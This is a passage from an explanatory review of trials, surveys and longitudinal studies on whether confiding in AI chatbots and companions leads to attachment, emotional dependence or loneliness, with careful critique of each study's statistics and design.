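| Comfort with disclosing | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | +1.9 (not significant) |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.4 |

People who discussed emotional topics were 6.7 points more comfortable sharing personal information than people who discussed policy, and the gap grew from 4.2 points in the first week to 9.3 in the fourth. The researchers assigned the topics at random, so this is good evidence that emotional conversation makes people more comfortable confiding in an AI, and that the effect grows with repetition. However, the gap could have widened partly because people who argued about policy every day became less comfortable.

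In the trial, emotional topics increased people's comfort with confiding more than warmth did, but their effect on sadness at stopping was small and uncertain (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 4.3 points). Warmth had little effect on comfort but a much larger effect on sadness. These results suggest that confiding is not the main route to emotional reliance, because we would then expect whatever made people most comfortable confiding to also make them saddest to stop.

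Emotional topics raised the reliance score more than warmth did, which seems to support the opposite view. But the score also includes acting on the AI's advice, and someone discussing a difficult boss gets more usable advice than someone debating rail policy.

None of this rules out a link between disclosure and reliance. Comfort is only a rough guide to what people reveal, and the emotional topics increased people's expectations of seeking AI companionship in future. People who felt sadder when the conversations ended also expected to seek more AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues suggest that use could create its own demand in this way, though the link with sadness is only a correlation between two answers from the same people.

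### Wanting more and liking less

Fading appeal and growing sadness could mean that people were coming to want the AI more while liking it less, as can happen in addiction. To look for this in individuals, the researchers estimated two trends for each participant. They used ratings of how likeable and engaging the conversations were to measure liking, and weekly sadness to measure wanting. They then sorted people by whether each trend went up or down:

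| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45% | 13% |
| Liking fell | 23% | 19% |

Kirk and colleagues describe the 23% who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency formation. That is a strong label, given that they sorted people only by the direction of each trend, so even very small changes count. Each person's wanting trend also rests on at most four weekly answers, the last given as the study was ending.

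Wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 42%. If the two trends were unrelated, about 29% of participants (0.68 × 0.42) would show both by chance. The actual share was lower because liking and wanting mostly moved together, so the size of this group doesn't show that the two were diverging.

Comparing the randomly assigned versions is more informative. Relationship-seeking AI raised the odds of being in this group by a factor of 1.28 relative to relationship-avoiding AI. An odds ratio is hard to interpret without a starting risk, which the published figures imply was about 21%:

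- odds with relationship-avoiding AI: 0.21 ÷ 0.79 = 0.266
- odds with relationship-seeking AI: 0.266 × 1.28 = 0.340
- risk with relationship-seeking AI: 0.340 ÷ 1.340 = 25.4%
- extra risk: 25.4% − 21% = 4.4 percentage points
- number needed to harm: 1 ÷ 0.044 = about 23

If 23 people used the warm AI instead of the cold one, we would expect one more of them to show this pattern. "Number needed to harm" is a term from epidemiology, and the "harm" here is a pair of trends in questionnaire answers, not a diagnosis of dependence.

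The estimate is also somewhat fragile. Another version of the paper gives an odds ratio of 1.32 and one extra case per 20 people. The tests were one-sided, checking only for an increase in risk, which makes statistical significance easier to reach.

### No lasting benefit from warmth

Relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood slightly more than relationship-avoiding AI did, by about 3 points out of 100 immediately after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month. It did not lead to better psychosocial health. The researchers combined standard questionnaires into one score for emotional health, which mainly reflected anxiety, depression and general wellbeing, and another for social health, which reflected loneliness and social contact. The difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding AI was −0.02 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.05 for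 social health.

The trial was large enough that the confidence intervals around this null result exclude benefits from warmth larger than 0.06 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.13 for social health. People assigned to emotional topics finished with emotional health 0.09 standard deviations worse than people assigned to politics, but this difference was only just statistically significant.

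It is harder to judge whether emotional conversations did harm, because everyone in the main trial used an AI. For comparison, the researchers ran a second trial in which 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again about a month later. The political group in the main trial ended with better emotional health than these people, and the emotional group ended with about the same. This suggests that emotional conversations did no direct harm but helped people less than something else might have.

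The researchers did not randomly assign people to a month of conversations or a single one, which makes this comparison weaker than the others. The same weakness affects the finding that goodbyes were more common after a month (44%) than after one conversation (28%). People who stay in a daily study for a month may also differ from people who answer a survey after a break.

The researchers did not randomise changes over time or differences between people either. Heavy AI users, for example, reported 11 points more sadness than people who had rarely or never used AI, but they may have been keener on AI to begin with. They also seemed to react more strongly to AI in general rather than to companionship in particular. The researchers ran 104 tests of whether personal characteristics changed the effect of combining a warm model with emotional topics, and none was significant after correction.

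### ChatGPT by text and by voice

Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also assigned each person to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, which made nine groups. Participants and ChatGPT exchanged more than 300,000 messages, or roughly 11 per participant per day.

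Neither the medium nor the type of conversation significantly affected any of the four main outcomes: loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use. People who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse on these measures in every condition. Those who trusted ChatGPT more, or found it more socially attractive, tended to be more emotionally dependent on it.

The researchers did not randomise how long people used ChatGPT, so loneliness or dependence may have led to heavy use, rather than the other way round.

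People who typed to the chatbot were more likely than people who spoke to it to share problems, seek support and express distress about it being unavailable. Conversations with the engaging voice drifted towards small talk, while people mostly asked the neutral voice for advice.

Typing seems to have encouraged more emotional disclosure than speaking. Fang and colleagues suggest that typing is more discreet, and that text lets users imagine whatever voice and personality suit them. In the street experiment with Cleverbot, however, people who spoke were more willing to share details such as email addresses.

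Participants who used text disclosed more than those who used voice, but they were not detectably more emotionally dependent. This is weak evidence against a strong link between disclosure and dependence, because text and voice differ in many other ways and a modest effect could have gone undetected.

Exploratory analyses linked emotional dependence to heavy use for practical purposes, such as getting advice or explanations, in conversations with little emotion on either side. Brief personal chats were associated with low dependence. A person might come to depend on an AI because it makes their decisions easier, without confiding in it. But these analyses looked at many patterns, and the assigned type of conversation made no significant difference, so this explanation is better treated as an idea to test in another trial.

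Like the main trial of relationship-seeking AI, this trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether people who used ChatGPT became lonelier than they would have been without it.

### Attachment without dependence

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared emotional use of AI with ordinary use. The researchers asked 89 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for five weeks typing to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about topics such as stress, relationships and health. Another 60 people used AI and the internet as they normally would. The researchers balanced the groups on gender, mental health conditions and previous AI use. They call the study exploratory rather than a randomised trial.

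Agreement with a statement about feeling attached to the AI rose by 61% in the active group and 28% in the comparison group, a difference of 33 percentage points. The confidence interval runs from 2 to 64 points, so the effect could be tiny or very large. Percentages also make small changes look large at the bottom of a five-point scale, where moving from 1 to 2 is a 100% increase. By the end, 40% of the active group agreed that they felt attached. The two groups also answered slightly different questions, because the active group rated its assigned assistant and the comparison group rated AI in general.

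The groups showed no such difference in dependence. The questionnaire covered reliance, excessive use, withdrawal, loss of control and damage to other parts of life. The change in the overall score differed between the groups by less than one percentage point, but the sample was so small that the interval includes differences of up to about 10 points in either direction.

Withdrawal alone rose by a statistically significant 18% in the active group, but it also rose by 16% in the comparison group. Without a comparison group, the increase would have looked like an effect of confiding in AI.

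The exit survey came closer to measuring emotional reliance. A third of the active group agreed that AI was a primary source of mental health and emotional support, against 8% of the comparison group. The researchers had asked the active group to use AI for such support every day, so the answers partly reflect those instructions. The groups barely differed on whether AI had reduced their time with friends and family, so there was no sign that it had displaced other people.

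Averages can hide strong reactions. One participant said of ChatGPT, "I cried saying goodbye to them on Monday night," and explained that it knew things about them that even close friends did not. Disclosure and attachment appear together here, as people worry they will. But the participant also valued ChatGPT's kindness and encouragement, and we can't tell how much each contributed to the attachment.

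Within the active group, people who already used AI frequently had a larger increase in withdrawal than occasional users, but a smaller increase in attachment. Different people may therefore be prone to each, which is one reason not to treat attachment as an early stage of dependence.

The study may also have understated what happens when people speak freely. Chandra and colleagues repeatedly reminded participants that researchers could read their conversations, and told them not to reveal anything identifying. These precautions were sensible, but they might well have led people to leave out the details that mattered most to them.

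### A companion compared with word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or to play word games without a chatbot. The companion had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships.

People with a stronger desire for social connection tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, although lonelier people did not. Those who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more. Guingrich and Graziano propose that a wish for connection leads people to treat the chatbot as a person, which lets it influence their social lives. Their analysis fits that explanation, but they did not randomise how humanlike people found the chatbot.

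*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also reports that, at a follow-up four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. The 2026 paper suggests that this result complicates claims that AI companions are inherently addictive. The comparison is useful because almost any pleasant daily activity can become a habit, but habit is different from emotional reliance.

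### Why the trials disagree

The results appear contradictory if every measure is treated as a measure of "dependence". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that some studies link heavy companion use to loneliness and emotional dependence, while others find less loneliness or no measurable effect. It attributes the variation to differences in users, chatbot design and patterns of use.

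Much of the disagreement among these trials disappears when sadness, attachment and dependence are treated as separate measures. Relationship-seeking AI made people sadder when the conversations ended, and daily emotional use seems to have made people feel more attached. Neither result means that people lost control of their use, since a person can be sorry to lose something and still manage well without it. Both Fang and colleagues and Chandra and colleagues measured dependence and found no significant differences between their groups.

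The trials also differed in size and in what they compared. Kirk and colleagues compared a model that acted like a friend with one designed to be distant, with about 800 people in each group. Fang's team compared versions of ChatGPT that were probably more alike, with about 330 people using each medium. An effect found in the first trial could easily have been too small to detect in the second.

All of the doses were low by the standards of enthusiastic users. Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes add up to 100 to 200 minutes over a month. The active group in the five-week study had to do only about six hours in total, which someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night would reach in three evenings. If dependence develops only with heavy use or over many months, none of these trials could have found it, so a follow-up of Chandra's participants a year later is valuable.

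Participants in these trials talked to the AI because researchers had asked them to, and they knew when the trial would end. Chandra's team deliberately recruited lonelier people, and about half of their participants reported a mental health condition, so their results do not come only from people with little need for support. But someone who turns to an AI after a divorce, with no end date in mind, could respond differently from a paid volunteer with the same loneliness score.

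AI models have also become much better at conversation since Chandra's study in the summer of 2024 and the relationship-seeking trial in the spring of 2025, so their appeal may fade more slowly. The trials provide little evidence on whether this would keep wanting and liking from diverging or simply strengthen both.

### No trial randomised disclosure

These trials randomised the AI's warmth, its memory, the topic and the medium, but not how much people disclosed. So none of them can show that disclosing to an AI causes reliance on it.

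Assigning emotional topics comes closest to testing the effect of self-disclosure, but it also changed the AI's replies and the help people got. A better experiment would give everyone the same chatbot and the same emotional subject, such as conflict with a partner. Researchers would randomly assign half of the participants to talk about their own relationship and half to talk about a fictional couple's. Both groups would have emotional conversations and receive sympathetic replies, but only the first would be asked to disclose anything about themselves. After several weeks, the researchers could take the chatbot away and measure how much people missed it and whom they turned to when upset.

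Even that would not isolate disclosure completely, because a chatbot replies differently to someone describing their own pain, and advice about a fictional couple is less useful. Some people would also include details from their own lives in the fictional story. Researchers could at least use the transcripts to check how much the instructions changed what people revealed, and whether the extra disclosure was intimate or just longer.

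## Surveys of what people want from robots and AI

Everyone in those trials talked to an AI because a researcher had asked them to, so surveys are a better guide to whether people want a machine's company. When asked about robots, people usually say they would rather have help with housework than company.

### Assistants, machines and servants

An early source for this finding is *What is a Robot Companion* (Dautenhahn, Woods and colleagues, 2005), a study of 28 students and staff at the University of Hertfordshire. Participants spent time in a mock living room with PeopleBot, a human-sized, mechanical-looking robot, then answered questions about what role a future robot companion should have in the home. Most wanted an assistant (79%) or a machine (71%), and 46% wanted a servant. Fewer than 18%, or at most five people, wanted a friend. All but one person wanted the robot to vacuum, but only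 three wanted it to look after their children.

Participants answered yes or no for each role, so someone who wanted an assistant could also say they wanted a friend. This makes the low figure more convincing, but 28 people from one university don't represent the public well. If five of them wanted a friend, the true share among similar people could plausibly be between 8% and 36%.

Most participants were open to talking to a robot, since 71% wanted it to communicate like a human. Dautenhahn and colleagues suggest that people saw friendship as something only a human could offer, and note that no robot then on sale could fully act as a friend. If the robots' limitations were the main objection, people's answers might change once machines became good at conversation.

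Better conversation might not win over many of the people who don't want a robot caregiver. Pew Research Center's *Americans' attitudes toward robot caregivers* reports a 2017 survey in which people read about a robot that would help an older person with chores, medication and emergencies, and "could serve as a companion for people who live alone". When asked about having one for themselves or a family member, 41% said they would be interested and 59% said they would not. Of those who were not interested, 54% gave as a reason that no robot could replace human touch or compassion.

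The scenario combined company with practical and medical help, so we can't tell how many of the 41% wanted the company. But 56% of respondents thought it likely that many older adults would treat such a robot like a human friend.

In an online study, *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance* (2025), Radka, Layne and Cakmak showed 76 people AI-generated pictures of robots doing eight jobs, such as laundry and helping someone dress. In the first of two experiments, 18 of 40 people preferred a set of special-purpose machines overall, 15 preferred one humanoid, and the rest were happy with either. In the second, the split was 58% to about 36% in favour of the special-purpose machines. The study found a mild preference for specialised machines, but none of the eight jobs was keeping someone company, so it doesn't show whether people prefer robots for tasks over companionship.

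A German survey did ask about both. *Smart Home 2026* (Rohleder, 2026) reports telephone interviews with 1,159 people aged 16 or over. Nearly half (48%) would use a humanoid robot only for simple tasks such as cleaning, and 14% agreed that humanoids could replace social contacts for them. Yet more people could imagine talking with one (57%) than having one in their household (48%).

The German figures depend heavily on the wording of the question. Someone can enjoy a robot's company without wanting it to replace their friends, so 14% probably understates the interest in companionship. The 57% probably overstates it, because talking to a robot could just mean asking about the weather. Answers to questions about care vary just as much. In research for the technology company Hexagon, *People want robots in warehouses and factories, not hospitals or schools* (2026), only 12% of adults would choose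 a robot for caregiving. But in YouGov's *Two in five Americans are interested in having a household robot* (2025), 55% were interested in a robot's help with caring for children or elderly people.

### The same ranking for chatbots

Several American surveys have asked comparable questions about chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, about half of whom used chatbots. YouGov surveyed 1,082 adult citizens in April for *AI Usage* (2026), showing each person a random 15 of 23 possible uses of AI. Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* surveyed 1,000 adults in November 2025.

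| Survey | Wording | Share of adults answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | Use chatbots "to search for information" | 42% (86% of chatbot users) |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Use chatbots "for emotional support or advice" | 10% (20% of chatbot users) |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Use chatbots "for companionship" | 4% (8% of chatbot users) |
| YouGov | Have used AI to "look up the answer to a question" | 60% |
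| YouGov | Have used AI to "get advice on a personal matter" | 25% |
| YouGov | Have used AI to "engage in conversation for companionship" | 14% |
| Verasight | Have "ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with an AI chatbot" | 6% |

The order of preference carries over to chatbots, which people use far more for information than for company. In the YouGov survey, 69% of respondents had not used AI for companionship and would not consider it, the highest refusal rate for any of the 23 uses.

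The two figures for companionship, 4% and 14%, differ by more than chance would explain. YouGov asked whether people had ever used AI for companionship, even once, while Gottfried and colleagues asked whether they do so now. YouGov also drew its sample from people who had signed up to take online surveys, whereas Gottfried and colleagues used a randomly recruited panel, which is usually better for estimating how common something is.

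Broader definitions give much higher numbers. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classes 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users". Its definition includes anyone who had used a language model for amusement in the past six months, and amusement was the most common qualifying use. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when lonely, which is about 5% of adult internet users (0.20 × 0.27) and close to the 4% above. The British survey in which a third of adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support also combined several purposes.

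Using AI for emotional support is more common than using it for companionship under any of these definitions. In Germany, the digital industry association Bitkom found that 20% of AI users discuss subjects such as stress, anxiety or loneliness with a chatbot. The same share of American chatbot users seek emotional support or advice. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) found that 46% of 5,023 American adults surveyed thought AI should play at least a small role in providing mental health support, while about two-thirds thought it should play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love.

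### Support that starts with a task

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that asking who wants an AI companion misses how people come to confide in one. Their first point is that emotional support often begins by accident, while someone is using a general-purpose system for a task. For example, someone asks ChatGPT to help with a tense email and complains about the colleague it is for. The chatbot responds with sympathy, and the person feels understood. Shi and colleagues compare this to a friendship at work, where two people collaborate for a while before one mentions something personal.

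Second, a good experience changes later choices. The person now believes that AI is good at emotional support, so they turn to it sooner next time. The chatbot is also always available, while a friend may be asleep or busy. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make some later ones more likely.

Some evidence suggests that people can start these relationships unintentionally. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed posts in a Reddit community for people with AI companions. About one post in six explained how the relationship began. Unintentional beginnings appeared in 10.2% of all posts and deliberate ones in 6.5%, and most of the unintentional ones started with practical use. However, everybody in the community had already become interested in AI companionship, so we can't use these posts to estimate what share of people who use ChatGPT for emails will come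 to confide in it.

*Digital Companionship* (2025) found a similar overlap among highly engaged users of ChatGPT and Replika, who often moved between practical help and companionship on either system. The Elon survey also fits the argument, since 83% of its companion users had used ChatGPT in the past six months and only 8% had used Character.AI. Shi and colleagues conclude that rules covering only dedicated companion apps would miss most of the emotional support that people get from AI.

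For path dependence, their main evidence is the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, which randomly assigned people to personal, open-ended or non-personal conversations. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours in total. Before and after the trial, they said whether they would rather discuss personal matters with a person or with an AI. At the start, they preferred people. Shi and colleagues report these changes:

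| Assigned conversations | Preference for humans | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Open-ended | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

The non-personal group used ChatGPT for about as long as the personal group, so familiarity alone probably doesn't explain the shift. Something about personal conversation seems to have made AI more appealing as a confidant.

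This is good evidence for the second part of the argument but not for the first. People in the personal group followed a daily prompt, such as asking ChatGPT to help them reflect on what they were most grateful for, so they did not come to these conversations by accident. The open-ended group is closer to ordinary use because its members chose their own subjects. But the averages don't show whether the people whose preferences changed were the ones who received unexpected support.

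The size of the shift is also hard to interpret because it is unclear from the text whether the figures are percentage points or relative changes. And a shift in preference is different from emotional reliance. When Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, people assigned to personal conversations were slightly less emotionally dependent on it than people in the open-ended group.

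Shi and colleagues acknowledge that people's self-reported preferences may not match their behaviour. This matters a lot because the paper's claim is about whom people actually turn to. Someone could like the idea of confiding in AI and still phone a sister after a bad day.

### Why people may not do what they tell pollsters

Stated preferences could be a poor guide to use even if everyone answers honestly, partly because people have to imagine the product. In the 2017 caregiver survey, 65% of respondents had heard nothing about such robots. Only 35% of that group were interested in having one, compared with 70% of people who had heard a lot. Enthusiasts may read more about robots, but familiarity may also make the idea seem less strange. Radka and colleagues concede that a picture cannot convey what it is like to share a room with a "6-foot moving metal object". Chatbots are easier to try,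 but about half of American adults don't use them, so many of those who reject AI companionship are also guessing what it would be like.

People also have to buy a robot, and they usually need a reason to spend the money. Cost was the most common worry in the 2025 household-robot survey, at 60%, and about a third of respondents would pay less than $500. A buyer who mainly wants clean floors will get a robot vacuum cleaner. Confiding in a chatbot doesn't require a similar decision. A person who already uses one for work can simply start telling it about personal matters, and may never think of themselves as having chosen a companion.

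People can become attached even to robots they buy for chores. GFU's *Binary hearts* (2025), a study for the consumer electronics industry, surveyed about 4,200 owners of household robots in the United States, China, Germany and Japan. Of those with a robot vacuum or mop, which few people are likely to buy for company, 28% felt that it was like a member of the family. That figure may overstate their attachment, since the study also recommends that manufacturers exploit such bonds to sell more products, and it is easy to agree with a whimsical statement.

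Finally, preferences can change with exposure. In the Google DeepMind study, people found it more acceptable to share intimate information with AI after five days of conversations. The shift that Shi and colleagues report took four weeks. Exposure can also put people off, as it did with the chatbot Mitsuku. A survey taken before people have had such conversations could therefore underestimate or overestimate how many will later want them.

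### The case that AI is still mostly a tool

The surveys can also be taken at face value, as showing that most users treat AI as a tool and that companionship is a minority use that attracts a lot of attention. None of the evidence above shows that most people are gradually coming to use AI as a companion. Shi and colleagues themselves cite company reports that only about 3% of interactions with ChatGPT and Claude involve emotional support. Among the chatbot users surveyed by Gottfried and colleagues, 72% thought that chatbots neither helped nor hurt their relationships with other people, and the rest were split almost evenly between help and harm.

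Even among the people whom the Imagining the Digital Future Center classes as companion users, 59% would rather talk with friends or family than with AI. Only 11% prefer AI, and 27% value both similarly. Just over half do not consider their chatbot a friend. When the researchers asked people to describe the relationship in their own words, the most common theme was that AI is just a tool.

This reading is right about proportions, but the 4% of American adults who use chatbots for companionship still amount to roughly ten million people. This reading also doesn't refute the argument about incidental support, because someone who regards ChatGPT as a tool may confide in it anyway. Among the companion users, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people, 31% considered it a friend, and 24% would miss it a lot if they could no longer discuss personal matters with it. At least some of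 them therefore confide in a chatbot without expecting to miss it a lot.

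## Studies of real use over months and years

Studies of real use cover people who have chosen to talk to chatbots for months or years. They come closer than a single survey or the short trials to showing whether people who confide in a chatbot grow to miss it more after another year. But the people in these studies also chose how much to confide, so anything that makes someone confide a lot, such as a period of loneliness, can look like a result of confiding.

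### People who come for fun

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people chat with characters that they or other users have created. About half had used it for more than a year. Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason, but 51% used terms such as "friend" or "companion" when asked to describe their relationship with the chatbots in a few keywords. Even among people who came mainly for entertainment, 53% used such terms.

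The wording of the question probably inflated these figures. According to the supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, the question included "friend, system, partner, tool" as examples. Two of the four describe relationships, and people in a hurry could have picked one of those. Each person also took the survey only once, so it can show that play and companionship overlap, but not that people came for fun and became attached later.

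The researchers also collected 4,664 chat sessions, containing about 465,000 messages, donated by 237 of the participants. About 80% of the donors who came mainly for entertainment had conversations involving emotional support, and 79% had romantic ones. People on Character.AI often act out stories, so it is hard to tell how much of this was sincere. One published example of emotional support describes a user who wants the strength to carry on a legacy during a conflict, which sounds more like a fantasy plot than real life.

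The donors were not typical users either. According to the table in the supplement, people who were more willing to disclose were more likely to donate their chats, and heavier users were less likely to, though the text below the table states the opposite about heavier users. Zhang and colleagues adjusted statistically for differences between donors and other users, but only in age, gender, relationship status and length of use. The donated chats therefore probably contain more intimate disclosure than the average user's chats.

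Suh and colleagues followed the same people for a year, so they could at least measure motive before outcome. They recontacted the participants in the five-week experiment by Chandra and colleagues, and 114 of the 149 replied. In August 2024, these people had rated their motives for using AI, and a year later they answered questions about problematic use.

| Motive in 2024 | Extra problematic use in 2025 | Share of the link that ran through emotional use |
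|---|---|---|
| Social | 0.33 | 77% |
| Escape | 0.31 | 52% |
| Entertainment | 0.29 | 57% |
| Practical | 0.20 | 94% |

The middle column shows how much higher people scored on a five-point scale of problematic use for each standard deviation increase in the motive. People who had wanted entertainment from AI scored almost as high as people who had wanted company or an escape.

"Emotional use" means using AI to manage one's feelings or to overcome difficulties. For the entertainment motive, Suh and colleagues' estimates give the 57% as follows, in standard deviations:

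- entertainment motive to emotional use: 0.40
- emotional use to problematic use: 0.61
- link through emotional use: 0.40 × 0.61 = 0.24
- rest of the link: 0.18
- share through emotional use: 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.18) = 57%

This suggests that playful users develop problematic use mainly when they also start using AI to cope. However, the survey measured emotional use and problematic use on the same day, so difficulty stopping could have led to emotional use. The two measures also seem to overlap, since the questionnaire behind the problematic-use scale covers turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety. Suh and colleagues warn that the percentages are unstable in such a small sample.

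The study also provides little evidence about serious problems. Only seven people scored above the midpoint of the problematic-use scale, and nobody averaged as high as "somewhat agree". The researchers had not measured problematic use in 2024, so some people may have had the same difficulties before the year began.

It is also unclear whether entertainment matters apart from the other motives. People who wanted entertainment also tended to want company and escape, with correlations of about 0.5. When Suh and colleagues put all four motives into one analysis, none clearly predicted problematic use independently of the other three. The table may mostly show that people who are keen on AI for any reason are more likely to have trouble with it later.

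On this evidence, people who come to a chatbot for fun can still use it emotionally, but neither study shows that play causes reliance. To test that, researchers would have to assign people to playful or practical use and follow them for months.

The follow-up included one such comparison, though of emotional use instead of play. Of the 114 people, 69 came from the group that had used AI for emotional conversation every day for five weeks, and 45 came from the comparison group. A year later, the two groups did not differ significantly in dependence, problematic use or loneliness after correction for multiple tests. The daily conversations left no obvious lasting habit, though a study this small could have missed a modest effect.

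### Disclosure and well-being on Character.AI

Zhang and colleagues asked participants six questions about well-being, covering matters such as loneliness, life satisfaction and belonging. People who used Character.AI mainly for companionship scored lower than other users, and the gap was wider among those who were more willing to disclose. The published estimates give:

gap in well-being = −0.28 − 0.38 × willingness to disclose

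At average willingness, companionship users scored 0.28 points lower than other users. At one standard deviation above average, they scored 0.66 points lower, and at one standard deviation below, they scored about 0.10 points higher. For comparison, single people scored about half a point lower than people in relationships.

Only about 130 people chose companionship as their main reason, so the result depends on a small group. The pattern was much weaker and not statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship users by their keywords instead. Participants rated how comfortable they felt sharing personal matters with chatbots, rather than how much they shared.

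Low well-being could easily have come before the disclosure. Zhang and colleagues found that, among the donated chats, about 61% of the highly disclosing conversations involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. People who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts were presumably already unhappy. A survey taken once cannot show whether they would have felt better, worse or the same if they had told nobody.

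Diyi Yang, one of the researchers, went further in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, arguing that people often "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". That may be true, but the survey did not measure changes in loneliness.

Zhang and colleagues report that the link between companionship use and low well-being was stronger among intensive users. Their estimates imply that this gap widened because heavier users with other main reasons, such as entertainment, reported higher well-being (0.30), while well-being hardly varied with intensity among companionship users (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01). So heavy playful use, at least, was not associated with lower well-being.

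This intensity score also includes two questions that come close to measuring emotional reliance. Participants tended to agree that they would be sorry if the chatbots were no longer available (5.0 out of 7 on average), but not that they felt out of touch after some time without them (3.6). The researchers combined these answers with others about daily use and pride in using chatbots, so their main results do not show how disclosure relates to reliance.

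People with fewer relatives and friends to confide in were more willing to disclose to chatbots and more likely to use them for companionship. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that the link between a small social circle and low well-being was weaker among companionship users, as it should have been if this use made up for a lack of friends. This does not show that companions make isolated people worse off.

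### Loneliness before and after chatbot use

To see whether loneliness or turning to AI for companionship comes first, researchers need to ask the same people several times. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026).

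At each survey, participants reported how often they had used chatbots socially in the previous four months. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions, having regular social conversations and seeking companionship (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). Between 26% and 30% of participants reported some social use each time. The average amount did not change significantly over the year, although some individuals may have increased their use.

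People who felt more emotionally isolated when surveyed tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People whose social use increased also tended to feel more isolated four months later. Together, these results fit researchers' worry that loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other.

But Folk and Dunn found that chatbot use predicted more loneliness only when they measured loneliness with a single question about feeling emotionally isolated. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of connection.

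In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so a year of chatbot use is less likely to change it. This is plausible, but the result for isolation may also have been due to chance, since the researchers tested two outcomes and found the effect in only one. They describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

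Knowing the order of events helps, but it does not establish the cause. Someone whose closest friend gradually stops calling might start using a chatbot in spring and feel fully isolated only by summer, even if the chatbot had no effect. Folk and Dunn asked about major events, such as moving house and breaking up with a partner, but such a list would not include a slowly fading friendship. Only 979 participants, fewer than half, completed all four surveys, and those who dropped out may have had a different experience.

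The time between surveys can also affect what a study finds. *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness* (2026) followed 753 Finnish adults through six surveys. Problematic internet use and loneliness rose together at the same survey, but neither predicted the other six or twelve months later. They may affect each other within days or weeks, an effect that surveys months apart could miss. Internet use covers much more than chatbots, so the findings are only roughly comparable to chatbot use.

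Dunn also describes an experiment that avoids the problem of what came first. She and her colleagues randomly assigned university students to talk to a supportive chatbot, talk to another student or write in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot did no better or worse than the journal. This suggests that a chatbot may do harm mainly when it replaces time with other people. Several of the experiments on disclosure had no journal group for comparison.

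In another experiment that Dunn describes, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have with somebody. Those who practised it with an AI were more likely to have the real conversation than those who used the AI for something unrelated.

### What Replika users wrote on Reddit

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, studied a year of Reddit posts by 1,984 people, from before and after they first wrote in a forum about Replika. They compared these people with Reddit users who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, users who posted about voice assistants, and users who posted about neither. Software estimated how many posts contained language typical of loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts.

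The researchers matched the groups on how often people posted, the words they used and how much distress their earlier posts expressed. They then compared how each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = change among Replika users − change among comparison users

They report that signs of loneliness and suicidal thoughts increased among Replika users relative to all three groups. However, the published changes within each group give a different impression. The table does not define them exactly, but they appear to be relative changes from the first year to the second:

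| Language in posts | Replika users | Chatbot users | Voice-assistant users | Other Reddit users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +3% | −43% | −47% | −30% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +12% | −19% | −10% | −17% |
| Depression | +8% | +3% | +18% | −4% |

If this reading is right, Replika users wrote about loneliness almost as much after joining the forum as before, and the apparent increase came mostly from the other groups writing about it less.

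Selection could produce exactly this pattern. Suppose that 4% of Replika users' posts sound lonely every year, because these people are lonely most of the time. Most other Reddit users average 2%. To find a fair comparison, researchers look for other users who also reached 4% that year, and many of the people they find were just having a bad year. In the following year, those people go back to normal:

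- change among Replika users: 4% − 4% = 0 points
- change among comparison users: 2% − 4% = −2 points
- estimated effect of Replika: 0 − (−2) = +2 points

Replika did nothing in this example, yet the calculation makes it look harmful.

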